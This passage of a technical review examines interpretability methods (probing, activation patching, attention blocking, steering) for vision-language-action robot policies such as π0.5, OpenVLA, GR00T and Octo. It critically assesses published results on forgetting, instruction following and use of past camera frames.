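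The backbone results of 63% to 75% are probably too high to be due to chance alone, so these models plausibly retain something relevant to the answers, though it could be no more than good visual features. A better test would show the same two faces with opposite instructions, "the more smiling person" and "the less smiling person", and keep all versions of a pair together in either the training set or the test set. A probe could then succeed only by combining the instruction with the picture. A second probe, trained to predict the side the robot chose, would help to show whether the later layers hold the correct answer alongside a different choice or hold only the choice.

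### How much robot training degrades visual features

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions damages a model's visual representations. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional map of hidden states for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife". The three groups were well separated in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. The researchers rightly call these maps illustrative only, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate with a linear probe.

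Their numerical evidence is a linear probe that sorts photographs into 100 categories, using features averaged over the image.

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| C-RADIOv3, a vision network | 87.3% |
| OpenVLA as released | 79.9% |
| OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning | 77.5% |
| OpenVLA after fine-tuning with visual alignment | 82.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. With the usual 50 test photographs per category, that is about three standard errors, so the choice of photographs probably doesn't explain the drop. However, the table has no error bars, and another training run might give a different figure. The drop is fairly small, although Kachaev and colleagues call it substantial. The model still sorts more than three-quarters of the photographs correctly, while guessing would get 1%.

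The table also does not show what OpenVLA lost in becoming a robot model, because it has no row for Prismatic, the model OpenVLA was built from before any robot training. The released OpenVLA had already trained on nearly a million robot episodes, so the 2.4-point drop measures only the loss from a further 1,400 simulated demonstrations.

Visual alignment adds a term to the training loss that rewards the model for keeping its middle-layer image features similar to those of C-RADIOv3. As expected of a model trained to resemble the best network in the table, it then does better on the probe. The robot's success rate also rose, from 49% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and from 74% to 83% with reworded instructions. Freezing the vision encoder, which should preserve its features perfectly, reduced success to 5% or less in every test.

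Alignment worked better on the middle layers of the backbone than on the vision encoder, so the researchers inferred that most of the damage was where the model combines images with words. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that when VLAs learned a series of new tasks, most of the change in their representations was in the multimodal and action-expert layers, with comparatively little in the vision encoder. A change in representation isn't necessarily a loss, since learning to act requires some change.

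Kachaev and colleagues also compared OpenVLA with Prismatic on VL-Think, an earlier version of the picture test. The robot has to put a carrot on the board that matches the instruction; Prismatic answered in text instead.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Traffic signs | Public-information signs | Weather icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 69% | 59% | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| OpenVLA | 69% | 40% | 29% | 24% | 32% |
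| OpenVLA with visual alignment | 82% | 48% | 28% | 30% | 27% |

They suggest that colour survives because it is useful for control and appears in robot data, while knowledge of signs and symbols fades because it is not useful for control and does not appear in the data. The results fit this explanation, and Act2Answer later found the same contrast, although both tests compare text with action. Of the three OpenVLA versions, the aligned model had the best features for recognising everyday objects, but it was no better at acting on traffic signs or weather icons. A high probe score on one kind of visual knowledge is therefore weak evidence of another kind.

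### Whether training on questions alongside actions preserves knowledge

If training on robot data alone causes forgetting, also training on pictures and text could reduce it. On Act2Answer, the three models trained on both averaged 63% over all categories, compared with 53% for the three trained mainly on robot data. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that joint training is associated with better answers to questions that require knowledge, and that it may help keep that knowledge available.

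The association depends heavily on Magma and, to a lesser extent, on Xiaomi-Robotics-R0. InternVLA-M1 was also trained jointly, but its average was the same as SpatialVLA's. π0.5 was trained jointly too, but it scored very low in Aissi and colleagues' tests, which makes it a clear counterexample for answers in text.

Even a consistent difference between the two groups would not show that joint training caused it, because the six models also differ in developer, original VLM, robot data and way of producing actions. Magma may have started from a VLM with more world knowledge, or its robot training may have changed less of that knowledge. The choice of which weights to train could also matter. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that agree with Hancock and colleagues' finding that LoRA, which trains only a small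 correction to the weights, preserves much of a VLM's ability without any joint training.

To isolate the cause, researchers have to train the same VLM on the same robot data, with and without the extra questions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a recipe that suits such a test. Every training batch mixes robot recordings with other material, mainly image captions. The recipe also includes text-only instructions unrelated to robots. If adding only those instructions improves the robot's performance, they probably do so by preserving what the model already knew, because they teach nothing directly about the robot's tasks.

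Joint training appears to help less when the comparison is within one architecture. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* trained VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, in different ways. The model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, within 10,000 steps of plain action training. The next table gives average success on three kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO: reworded instructions, swapped objects and swapped positions.

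| Training | LIBERO-PRO success |
|---|---|
| Plain action training | 61.0% |
| Backbone frozen | 43.1% |
| Joint training, with the action part's gradients kept out of the backbone | 48.5% |
| Anchoring to a frozen copy of the VLM | 68.1% |
| Anchoring, plus predicting the direction of movement in words | 71.9% |

Joint training did worse than plain action training, but this version of it also blocked the action part from changing the backbone, so either difference could explain the result. The benchmark mostly tests familiar tasks under changed conditions, so a model could keep its knowledge of celebrities without scoring any higher. The policy with the frozen backbone, for example, kept everything the VLM knew and was still the worst of the five.

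Anchoring penalises the backbone when its hidden states move away from those of the original VLM on the same input. With both anchoring and the direction words, the model kept about 65% of its accuracy on GQA. The same two changes were also tested on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green mug. When asked for a pink mug, the robot with plain training took the green one in 18 of 20 attempts, while the robot trained with both changes took the pink one every time. The robots had the same architecture and training demonstrations, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, so the difference probably comes from the training objective. The robot trained with both changes still put the pink mug on the plate in only 40% of attempts, mostly because it had trouble with the plate's new position.

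## When the instructed object is encoded but the robot picks another

If someone asks for the pink mug and the robot takes the green one, the policy may have failed to encode the word "pink", or it may have encoded the word and reached for the familiar mug anyway. To investigate this, Jiang and colleagues kept each scene fixed and changed only the name of the object to pick up. With this kind of instruction, they recorded where the arm went and trained probes to read the new name from the policy's layers.

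### Asking for another object in the same scene

Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object contains six objects, one of which is the usual target. Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction to name one of the other five, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" might become a request for the milk. Every alternative was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They ran a similar test on real robots, with six arrangements of the same six objects.

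The table gives the share of trials in which the arm made a committed attempt at each object, followed by the share in which it completed the task with that object.

| Policy and setting | Original object: went for it / completed | Requested object: went for it / completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% / 69.5% | 13.0% / 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% / 74.2% | 10.8% / 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% / 90.9% | 1.3% / 0.5% |
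| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% / 90.8% | 4.2% / 3.3% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 98.3% / 95.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 96.3% / 84.4% | 1.8% / 1.3% |

A robot that chose among the six objects at random would go for the requested one about 17% of the time, so every policy did worse than chance. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict video, which evidently did not help. In simulation, π0.5 completed 88% of its attempts when it went for the requested object, compared with 80% for the original object, so poor motor skill doesn't explain its result.

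The exact rate probably depends on the checkpoint and the choice of objects, since π0.5 completed 37.7% of the tasks with a new object in Hou and Zhao's LangGap tests on the same suite.

### Nonsense nouns and sentences

The policies might have chosen the original object because they ignore language altogether. To check, Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns, such as "volcano", or the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as "The robot should avoid the shark without touching the trophy". Success still meant completing the original task, so a drop in success shows that the words affected the movement, but not that the robot tried to obey them.

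| Suite and instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Object, random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Object, random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Goal, original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Goal, random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| Goal, random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

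The ten Goal tasks share one layout, so a policy with no useful instruction should complete about one in ten. With random sentences as instructions, all four policies fell to roughly that level or below. In the Object suite, the scene reveals the target, and the policies often completed the task even with random sentences.

Random nouns had only a small effect on the Object suite, but half of its ten instructions may have kept the target's name. Jiang and colleagues chose which nouns to replace by matching each instruction against a list of 45 object words. The published list includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce", but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". If their code follows that list, those five instructions lost only the word "basket". The test with another visible object is therefore much better evidence that the target's name has little influence.

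### What the target probe reads

Jiang and colleagues then probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the name of the requested object. They used 60 combinations of scene and target from the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, which have six possible targets each, and another 36 from the real-robot scenes. For each combination, they ran the frozen model once and averaged the hidden states of the instruction tokens at each layer. A linear probe on these averages identified the requested object almost perfectly on held-out combinations, both before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks.

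This score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction contains the answer. The sentence is the same every time except for the object's name. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the sum of the word vectors for the $m$ tokens that never change, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ the sum for the $n_k$ tokens that name object $k$. Before the first layer, the average is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_k = \frac{\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{e}_k}{m + n_k},$$

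which depends only on the name. All six combinations that ask for milk start with exactly the same average. A probe that has seen one of them in training can recognise the other five without any information from the camera. Near-perfect accuracy in later layers shows that the network hasn't erased the word, which is worth knowing, but the model may never have connected "milk" with the carton on the table.

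The researchers also trained probes to identify the scene, and these too were almost perfect. Each object name occurs in six of the ten LIBERO scenes, so a probe using only the name could be right at most one time in six. Information from the image must therefore have reached the instruction tokens. But each scene was always the same picture, so the probe could identify it from any visible difference, and its accuracy doesn't show that the model had located the requested object.

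### A probe for the link between word and object

A better test would have a probe predict the requested object's position in new layouts. Suppose milk and ketchup swap places between two layouts, and the label is how many centimetres the requested object is to the right of the table's centre.

| Instruction | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the milk | 10 | -10 |
| Pick up the ketchup | -10 | 10 |

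If a layer holds the name and the layout without combining them, a linear probe's prediction is the sum of a contribution from each. Its predictions must then have the same sum on both diagonals of the table. The correct positions add up to 20 on one diagonal and -20 on the other, so no linear probe on such a layer can get all four right. If a linear probe succeeds on many pairs like these, the model must already have combined the name with the layout in the layer being probed.

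Researchers could run this test on π0.5's image tokens, which can take in information from the instruction. They could also label each image patch by whether it shows the requested object. The patch with the milk carton would be labeled "yes" when the instruction asks for milk and "no" when it asks for ketchup, even though the picture is the same. A third option is to read the requested object's position from the action tokens, which would show whether the link is still present in the action expert. Recovering only the object's name from image or action tokens would not be enough, because the network could copy the word there without finding the object.

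Jiang and colleagues report none of these tests. All their probes read averaged instruction tokens. They state in the appendix that high probe accuracy does not show that the policy uses the information or has matched the instruction to the right object in view.

### Between the words and the movement

They did run several other analyses to find out what happens to the instruction on its way to the action. In the first, they took hidden states from the middle of the action-generating network and passed them directly through the model's own output step, which gives a rough estimate of the movement the model has computed so far. They compared these estimates under the original and changed instructions, keeping the camera image and the starting noise the same. Random sentences changed the predicted movement most, followed by names of other visible objects, then names of absent objects.

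Changing the name therefore affects how the model computes the action. But the analysis measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the movement shifted towards the milk. Visible objects may also have a larger effect because their names are familiar from the training instructions, where most of the random nouns don't appear. The analysis uses one successful rollout per model.

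Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action expert's input. Attention gives each source token a weight and adds a vector scaled by that weight to the action tokens. The researchers summed these vectors over all layers and heads, measured their lengths, and calculated the instruction tokens' share of the total. If the instruction's vectors had a combined length of 2 and all the others a combined length of 6, the share would be 25%.

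| Model | LIBERO | RoboTwin | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

They describe these contributions as relatively weak. I find it hard to call the LIBERO figures weak, because a short instruction makes up a quarter of the total with far fewer tokens than the camera images. The instruction's share is also a poor predictor of how sensitive the model is to the instruction. Random sentences cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and the standard version of RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was some 15 times larger on LIBERO.

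In one example, when the target was changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the target's tokens still attended to the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. One would expect this if the model had failed to connect the new name with the right bottle, but it is a single example.

The last two analyses concern how fine-tuning reorganises the averaged instruction states. On two-dimensional maps of π0.5, the original model's states grouped by the object named, but after fine-tuning those in the middle layers grouped by scene. The researchers then split the states of both models into 12 shared components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene explained beyond what the target explained, and vice versa. After fine-tuning, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the target from the second layer onwards. A probe can still read the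 target because it can detect small differences that the largest components don't reflect.

A stronger dependence on the scene isn't necessarily a fault, because the milk's position changes from scene to scene, and a policy that correctly connected "milk" with its position would also need scene information in these tokens. The calculation includes only separate, additive effects of scene and target, so a link between a name and a place would show up mostly in the variation that neither effect explains, as it did in the example with the two layouts. Jiang and colleagues caution that these analyses describe what accompanies the failure and do not establish its cause.

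### When language decides the task

The Goal results suggest that π0.5 can use language when the scene leaves several tasks open. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this on five VLAs, with ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, as a control. In an early abstract, based on more than 25,000 rollouts of three models, Grant and colleagues reported that "vision completely dominates language" and that policies did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The current version covers more than 420,000 rollouts and no longer supports that conclusion. The table shows success with the correct instruction and then with an empty one.

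| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | – | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – | – |

Every policy tested on Goal needed the instruction. On Object, the results range from almost no effect for OpenVLA-OFT to complete failure for SmolVLA, so vision does not dominate language in all VLAs. The suites probably give different results because Goal pairs the same scene with ten different instructions during training, so a policy that ignored the instructions would imitate the demonstrations badly.

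A model can also need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. In 220 Object rollouts, changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. This broadly agrees with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who saw 13% of rollouts follow the new name, though a comparison of average positions could miss such a minority.

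Grant and colleagues' probes classified the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with 99.3% accuracy from π0.5's backbone. The objection to the target probe applies here too, because the instruction types differ in wording. They also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found that switching off a single feature often made no difference to task success. This was true in 92% of concept-task combinations for OpenVLA-OFT and 54% for π0.5. They interpret this as a sign that the models spread a concept over several features.

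Injection means writing hidden states recorded during one task into the network during another. In π0.5, overwriting the action tokens in the last two layers of the action expert with these states produced movements closer to the recorded task than to the instructed one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The robot completed the instructed task in only 2.6% of episodes. Random values of the same size produced movements closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give.

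The effect was weaker in some other models. With near-ties excluded, the rate was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, but 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 rollouts.

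Grant and colleagues conclude that the scene selects a "motor program" tied to fixed positions in the workspace. For π0.5, I think the injection experiment supports this less than it appears to. The last layers feed directly into the output, so overwriting every action token there comes close to replaying the recorded commands. A replayed reach will miss an object that has moved, whatever the policy would normally do. Without injection, the same policy did go to the moved object. The injection also overrides both the camera image and the instruction, so it can't show which of the two normally matters more.

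A smaller experiment is more informative about language. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless function words, and π0.5 completed the intended Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then shifted the hidden states at the instruction's positions, in one early layer of the backbone, towards those that the real instruction produces. Successes rose to 113, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Random shifts of the same size gave 6 successes, and shifts taken from another task gave 2. So in the Goal suite, what π0.5 encodes at the instruction tokens helps determine which task it carries out. The researchers did not test whether such a shift could overrule a competing instruction, as it would have to in the ketchup and milk case.

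### How the instruction reaches the movement

The instruction might influence π0.5's action expert directly through the instruction tokens, or indirectly through the image tokens, which can absorb information from the instruction tokens in the backbone. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked these routes one at a time by preventing some tokens from attending to others. The table shows π0.5's success over 200 episodes per suite.

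| What they blocked in π0.5 | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Action expert's access to the text | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Action expert's access to the images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Exchange between images and text in the backbone | 71.5% | 77.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| That exchange and the expert's access to the text | 46.0% | 70.5% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

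Shi and colleagues infer that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language. I read the Goal column differently. The Goal tasks differ only in their instructions, yet π0.5 completed 96.5% of them when its action expert could not attend to the text. Success fell to about 10% once the image tokens could no longer exchange information with the text. The simplest explanation is that information about the instruction passes into the image tokens in the backbone, and the action expert reads it from them.

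If so, Jiang and colleagues probed tokens that the expert may barely need. Their estimate of the instruction's share would also miss any part of the instruction that arrives through the image tokens. This makes the image tokens the most promising place to look for a link between the requested name and the object in view. However, the two groups may have used different checkpoints of π0.5, and Shi and colleagues tested this only on familiar tasks.

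The Long column shows why blocking experiments need careful reading. Stopping the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the expert's access to the text raised it to 71.5%. The text tokens seem to have become misleading once they were cut off from the images. In a separate test, removing only the words of the instruction from the expert's view lowered π0.5's success by 1.3 points on average over the four suites. Most of the drop to 39.0% on Long therefore probably came from losing the start marker and the newline around the instruction, not the words.

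OpenVLA's success, by contrast, fell to 0% in every suite when its action tokens could not attend to the text, and to between 1% and 44% when they could not attend to the images. Its text tokens come after the image and gather information from it, so blocking them removes visual information too. The result therefore does not show that OpenVLA relies more on what the words mean.

Shi and colleagues also changed object names in the instructions for the Long tasks. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, while some other replacements had little effect. They conclude that language somewhat influences the movement but doesn't reliably redirect it.

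### What the arm and the probe show together

When the arm reaches for the ketchup after a request for milk, the movement doesn't reveal whether the policy failed to retain the word, failed to connect it with the carton, or located the carton but repeated its usual reach. The first explanation is unlikely for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, because the probes could still read the object's name under the same kind of request that the arm failed to follow.

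The other two explanations remain open. Fang and colleagues' test on LIBERO-CF gives some support to the last one, because π0.5 touched the named object much more often after they removed the familiar object. Running a position probe on the trials in which the arm goes to the wrong object could distinguish the two explanations more directly.

| Position the probe reads when the arm goes to the ketchup | Most likely explanation |
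|---|---|
| The milk's, in both the backbone and the action expert | The model has found the milk, but the familiar movement wins |
| The milk's in the backbone, the ketchup's in the action expert | The link between word and object exists but does not determine the expert's choice |
| The ketchup's in both | The model has not connected the word "milk" with the carton, or the scene has already overridden the request |

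The probe would first have to work on trials in which the robot picks the instructed object. Otherwise, a failure to read the milk's position could mean that the probe was applied to the wrong tokens or needed more training data. Even if the probe read the position clearly, it would take an intervention to show whether the policy relies on it.

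## Changing hidden states to test whether the action depends on them

A probe may read the milk's position from numbers that the policy doesn't use, because the probe and the policy are trained separately. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the requested object's side, each +1 for left and -1 for right, and the action expert reads only the first copy. A probe that reads the second copy will always be right, but changing that copy from +1 to -1 flips the probe's answer without changing where the arm goes. Researchers have to change the numbers and see what the policy does to find out which ones affect the action.

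### Replacing hidden states with those from another episode

In activation patching, a researcher runs the policy on one input, the donor, and saves the hidden states. The researcher then runs the policy on a second input, the recipient, replaces some of its hidden states with the donor's, and lets the remaining layers compute the action.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this to π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. It measures the effect as

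$$E = \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{q}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the change the patch makes to the arm's predicted path, and $\mathbf{q}$ is the change from naming the other object in the instruction, in the same scene without a patch. If naming the other object moves the end of the path 20 cm to the right, and the patch moves it 14 cm to the right and 5 cm up, $E$ is $(14 \times 20)/20^2 = 0.7$. The 5 cm upward shift doesn't affect $E$, so $E$ measures movement towards the other object but may not reflect damage to the rest of the movement.

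The researchers first replaced what the action expert receives from the backbone, one layer at a time and then three neighbouring layers at a time. In π0.5, the best single layer gave an $E$ of over 0.35, and the best group of three gave over 0.70. Most other layers had little influence.

Choosing the donor carefully can also show what the replaced states represent. In the recipient scene, for example, the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In the donor scene, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the arm goes left in both scenes. When the donor's states replace the recipient's, the recipient's arm should go right if those states represent the name "banana", but still go left if they represent a location.

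Using such comparisons, the researchers found that in the early and middle layers, the noun's token determines which object the model selects. In later layers, text tokens carry the location. In π0.5 the image tokens carry it too, which fits the earlier evidence that the instruction reaches the model's action expert through the image tokens. The patching tests used predicted paths from the first moment of an episode, not rollouts.

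The researchers ran rollouts to check which layers the expert needs. They trained a MolmoBot whose expert could read only layers 23 to 25 of the backbone, and it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the released model to read a single layer, it scored 44.5% with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 when it could read all layers. The other connections are evidently unnecessary, though the retrained MolmoBot may have learned to do without connections that the original used.

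A patch can mislead by combining states that never occur together. If the donor's scene has different lighting or a different arm pose, the later layers may react to that mismatch rather than to the object's name. A donor that differs in the same incidental ways but calls for the same action is a useful control. Patches near the output need particular caution because they can replay the donor's movement, as Grant and colleagues' injections into the last layers of π0.5 probably did.

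A patch can also miss a layer's influence if it replaces the wrong tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that, in nine VLMs, replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while replacing the image tokens reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole sequence.

The size of a change in the hidden states is not a reliable guide to its effect on the action. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on GR00T's action computation but hardly altered the overall geometry of its hidden states. They also tested an estimate of patching that needs less compute, which multiplies the change in the hidden state by the slope of the model's error at the starting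 point. The estimate closely matched real patching in GR00T but not in π0.5, so a map of important layers based on slopes alone may be wrong.

### Removing a decoded direction

Removing a direction is a more targeted change, because it leaves everything at right angles to the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ alone:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

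With weights of 3 and 4 and hidden values of 2 and 1, the reading before any offset is 10. The formula subtracts 1.2 from the first value and 1.6 from the second, which leaves 0.8 and -0.6 and a reading of 0. If the robot then picks objects at random but still grasps them well, the policy probably needed that direction to choose between objects. Removing a random direction should have much less effect.

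Setting a probe's reading to zero can itself disrupt the network. If the readings normally lie between 8 and 12, a reading of 0 is far outside that range, and the arm may fail for that reason alone. Setting the reading to its average, 10, removes the differences between episodes and stays within the usual range.

A robot that acts the same after information is removed may have another copy of it, as did the policy with two copies of the object's side. This may be why switching off single features often changed nothing in Grant and colleagues' tests. Researchers can check for remaining copies by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still read the information, they haven't yet tested what the policy does without it.

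### Blocking attention

Researchers can also block attention between two groups of tokens by setting the attention weights from one group to the other to zero in chosen layers, without directly editing the hidden states. If the action changes, it depended on something passed between the groups in those layers, but the test doesn't identify what was passed.

Blocking attention to a token also changes the remaining weights, because attention weights have to add up to 1. If a token gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to three others and a researcher blocks the third, the first two weights double to 0.4 and 0.6. A failure may come from this unusual mixture rather than the missing information, and a success may mean that the information took another route. Blocking a group of irrelevant tokens that normally receive as much attention provides a useful comparison.

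### Adding a direction

Steering usually adds a multiple of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

The best evidence that an action depends on a hidden state is a graded effect that matches the prediction, reverses when $\alpha$ changes sign, and is larger than the effect of random directions of the same length. Buurmeijer and colleagues got graded changes in π0's motor commands by changing its hidden states, and Jeong and colleagues could raise or lower a mug by shifting hidden states along a chosen direction.

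Even a perfect result shows only that the direction can control the arm. In normal use, the hidden state may never vary along that direction, or may vary along it for some other reason. Large values of $\alpha$ make the result weaker evidence about normal use, because they push the hidden state outside the range that occurred in training. Researchers can compare the steered states with ordinary ones and keep $\alpha$ small enough to stay within their range.

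### Past camera frames in Octo and CronusVLA

Liao and Cao combined probing, replacement, blocking and steering in one study to test whether policies that receive several camera frames use the earlier ones. Most of their tests were on Octo-Small, a policy with only 27 million parameters that takes in the current and the previous frame. Each experiment used some or all of 250 pairs of consecutive images from BridgeData V2.

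A linear probe on the tokens for the previous frame predicted that frame's content with an $R^2$ of up to 0.389. But consecutive frames look much alike, so Liao and Cao subtracted what the current frame could already predict:

$$r = s_{t-1} - \hat{s}_{t-1\mid t}, \qquad A_4 = R^2\big(g(\phi),\, r\big).$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the content of the previous frame, $\hat{s}_{t-1\mid t}$ is a linear prediction of it from the current frame, and $r$ is the remainder. The probe $g$ has to predict $r$ from $\phi$, a pooled summary of the previous frame's tokens. If a patch of the previous image had brightness 0.70 and the linear prediction is 0.66, the probe has to predict the remaining 0.04. The highest $A_4$ was 0.019, so the probe explained at most about 2% of the variance in the remainder.

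This is good evidence that most of the first score came from the resemblance between frames, but weaker evidence that the tokens hold nothing else about the past. The tokens come from the previous image, yet the first probe failed to explain about 60% of the variance in that image. A probe this imprecise could easily miss a small movement between frames, especially since pooling discards its location.

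Liao and Cao then replaced the previous frame's hidden states with those from another episode and measured how far the predicted action moved. In a run with 160 pairs, replacing them at layer 4 moved the action by 0.095 when the current frame was clear and by 0.138 when it was completely black, a difference of 0.043 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.069). Blurring the current frame or covering part of it did not significantly change the effect.

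They conclude that Octo uses the past only as a fallback when the current frame is almost completely lost. Their figures support a weaker claim, that the past affects the action more when the frame is blacked out, since a different history also changed the action when the frame was clear. A black frame is also an input that Octo rarely or never receives, and only 3 of the 250 pairs contained anything like a natural loss of view.

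The table gives results from 200 pairs. The last column comes from a separate test that blocked Octo's readout tokens, which feed its action output, from attending to the previous frame.

| Layer | Shift from replacing history, clear frame | Shift from replacing history, black frame | Extra shift under blackout | Extra shift when attention to history is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
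| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.090 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.137 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | -0.005 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.053 |

Liao and Cao take the drop at layer 6 to mean that the action no longer depends on history from the middle of the network onwards. But the readout tokens may already have copied information from the history tokens in earlier layers, and replacing the history tokens later wouldn't remove it. The drop therefore shows where the copying stops, but the action may still depend on the information already copied.

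Liao and Cao's correction for randomness could also hide small effects. Octo generates actions partly from random noise, so replacing a state with itself still moved the average action by about 0.15. They subtract this amount from every result. If a real shift of 0.05 is at right angles to a random shift of 0.15, the total is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.158$, and the subtraction leaves 0.008. *Causal Analysis* avoids this problem by giving both runs the same starting noise.

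Liao and Cao's steering test gives the clearest case of a direction that can be decoded but is apparently unused. A linear probe could tell previous-frame tokens from current-frame tokens with 100% accuracy. But when they pushed the current frame's tokens along the probe's direction, Octo did not rely more on history than after a random push of the same size. In another test, they blacked out the current frame and restored the previous frame's clean hidden states, and the action did not recover. That result is less informative because the previous frame's states were probably already intact.

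CronusVLA, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that passes a summary of each past frame to its action network, also had an $A_4$ of about zero, at -0.011. Yet replacing its history moved the action by 0.050 when the current frame was clear and by only 0.036 when it was black, so the model relied on history less during a blackout. Using another episode's history shifted its action towards that episode's action, by 0.167 more than a random replacement did. Liao and Cao contrast this with Octo, which they call blind to the content of its history. But in one of their checks, Octo's action also moved modestly towards the other episode's action, by 0.069 over a different baseline.

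The largest model in the study is far smaller than π0.5 or OpenVLA, and most well-known VLAs don't take earlier frames as input. Liao and Cao also used only recorded images. A shift in a predicted action may disappear when the robot sees the next image and corrects itself, or it may grow over many steps, and only rollouts can show which happens.

### Reading concepts through the model's own vocabulary

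A probe needs labelled examples, which are scarce for concepts like speed or caution. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided them by using the vocabulary a VLA inherits from its VLM. Each transformer layer contains a feedforward network, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

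The activation $f_i(x)$ depends on the input, while the value vector $w_i$ stays the same. Because $w_i$ has the same length as the model's final hidden state, the researchers could pass it through the model's output layer and see which vocabulary entries it makes more likely. This method needs no labels, training or robot recordings. One vector in the VLA they studied made "tough", "strength" and "toughest" more likely.

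Among ten random value vectors sampled per layer, about the same share were interpretable in PaliGemma and in the VLA built on it. A vector counted as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 entries followed a common pattern. Robot training therefore seems to leave much of this organisation in the weights. But the vectors are the same for every input, so they show what the network could add to a hidden state, not what it adds while controlling the arm.

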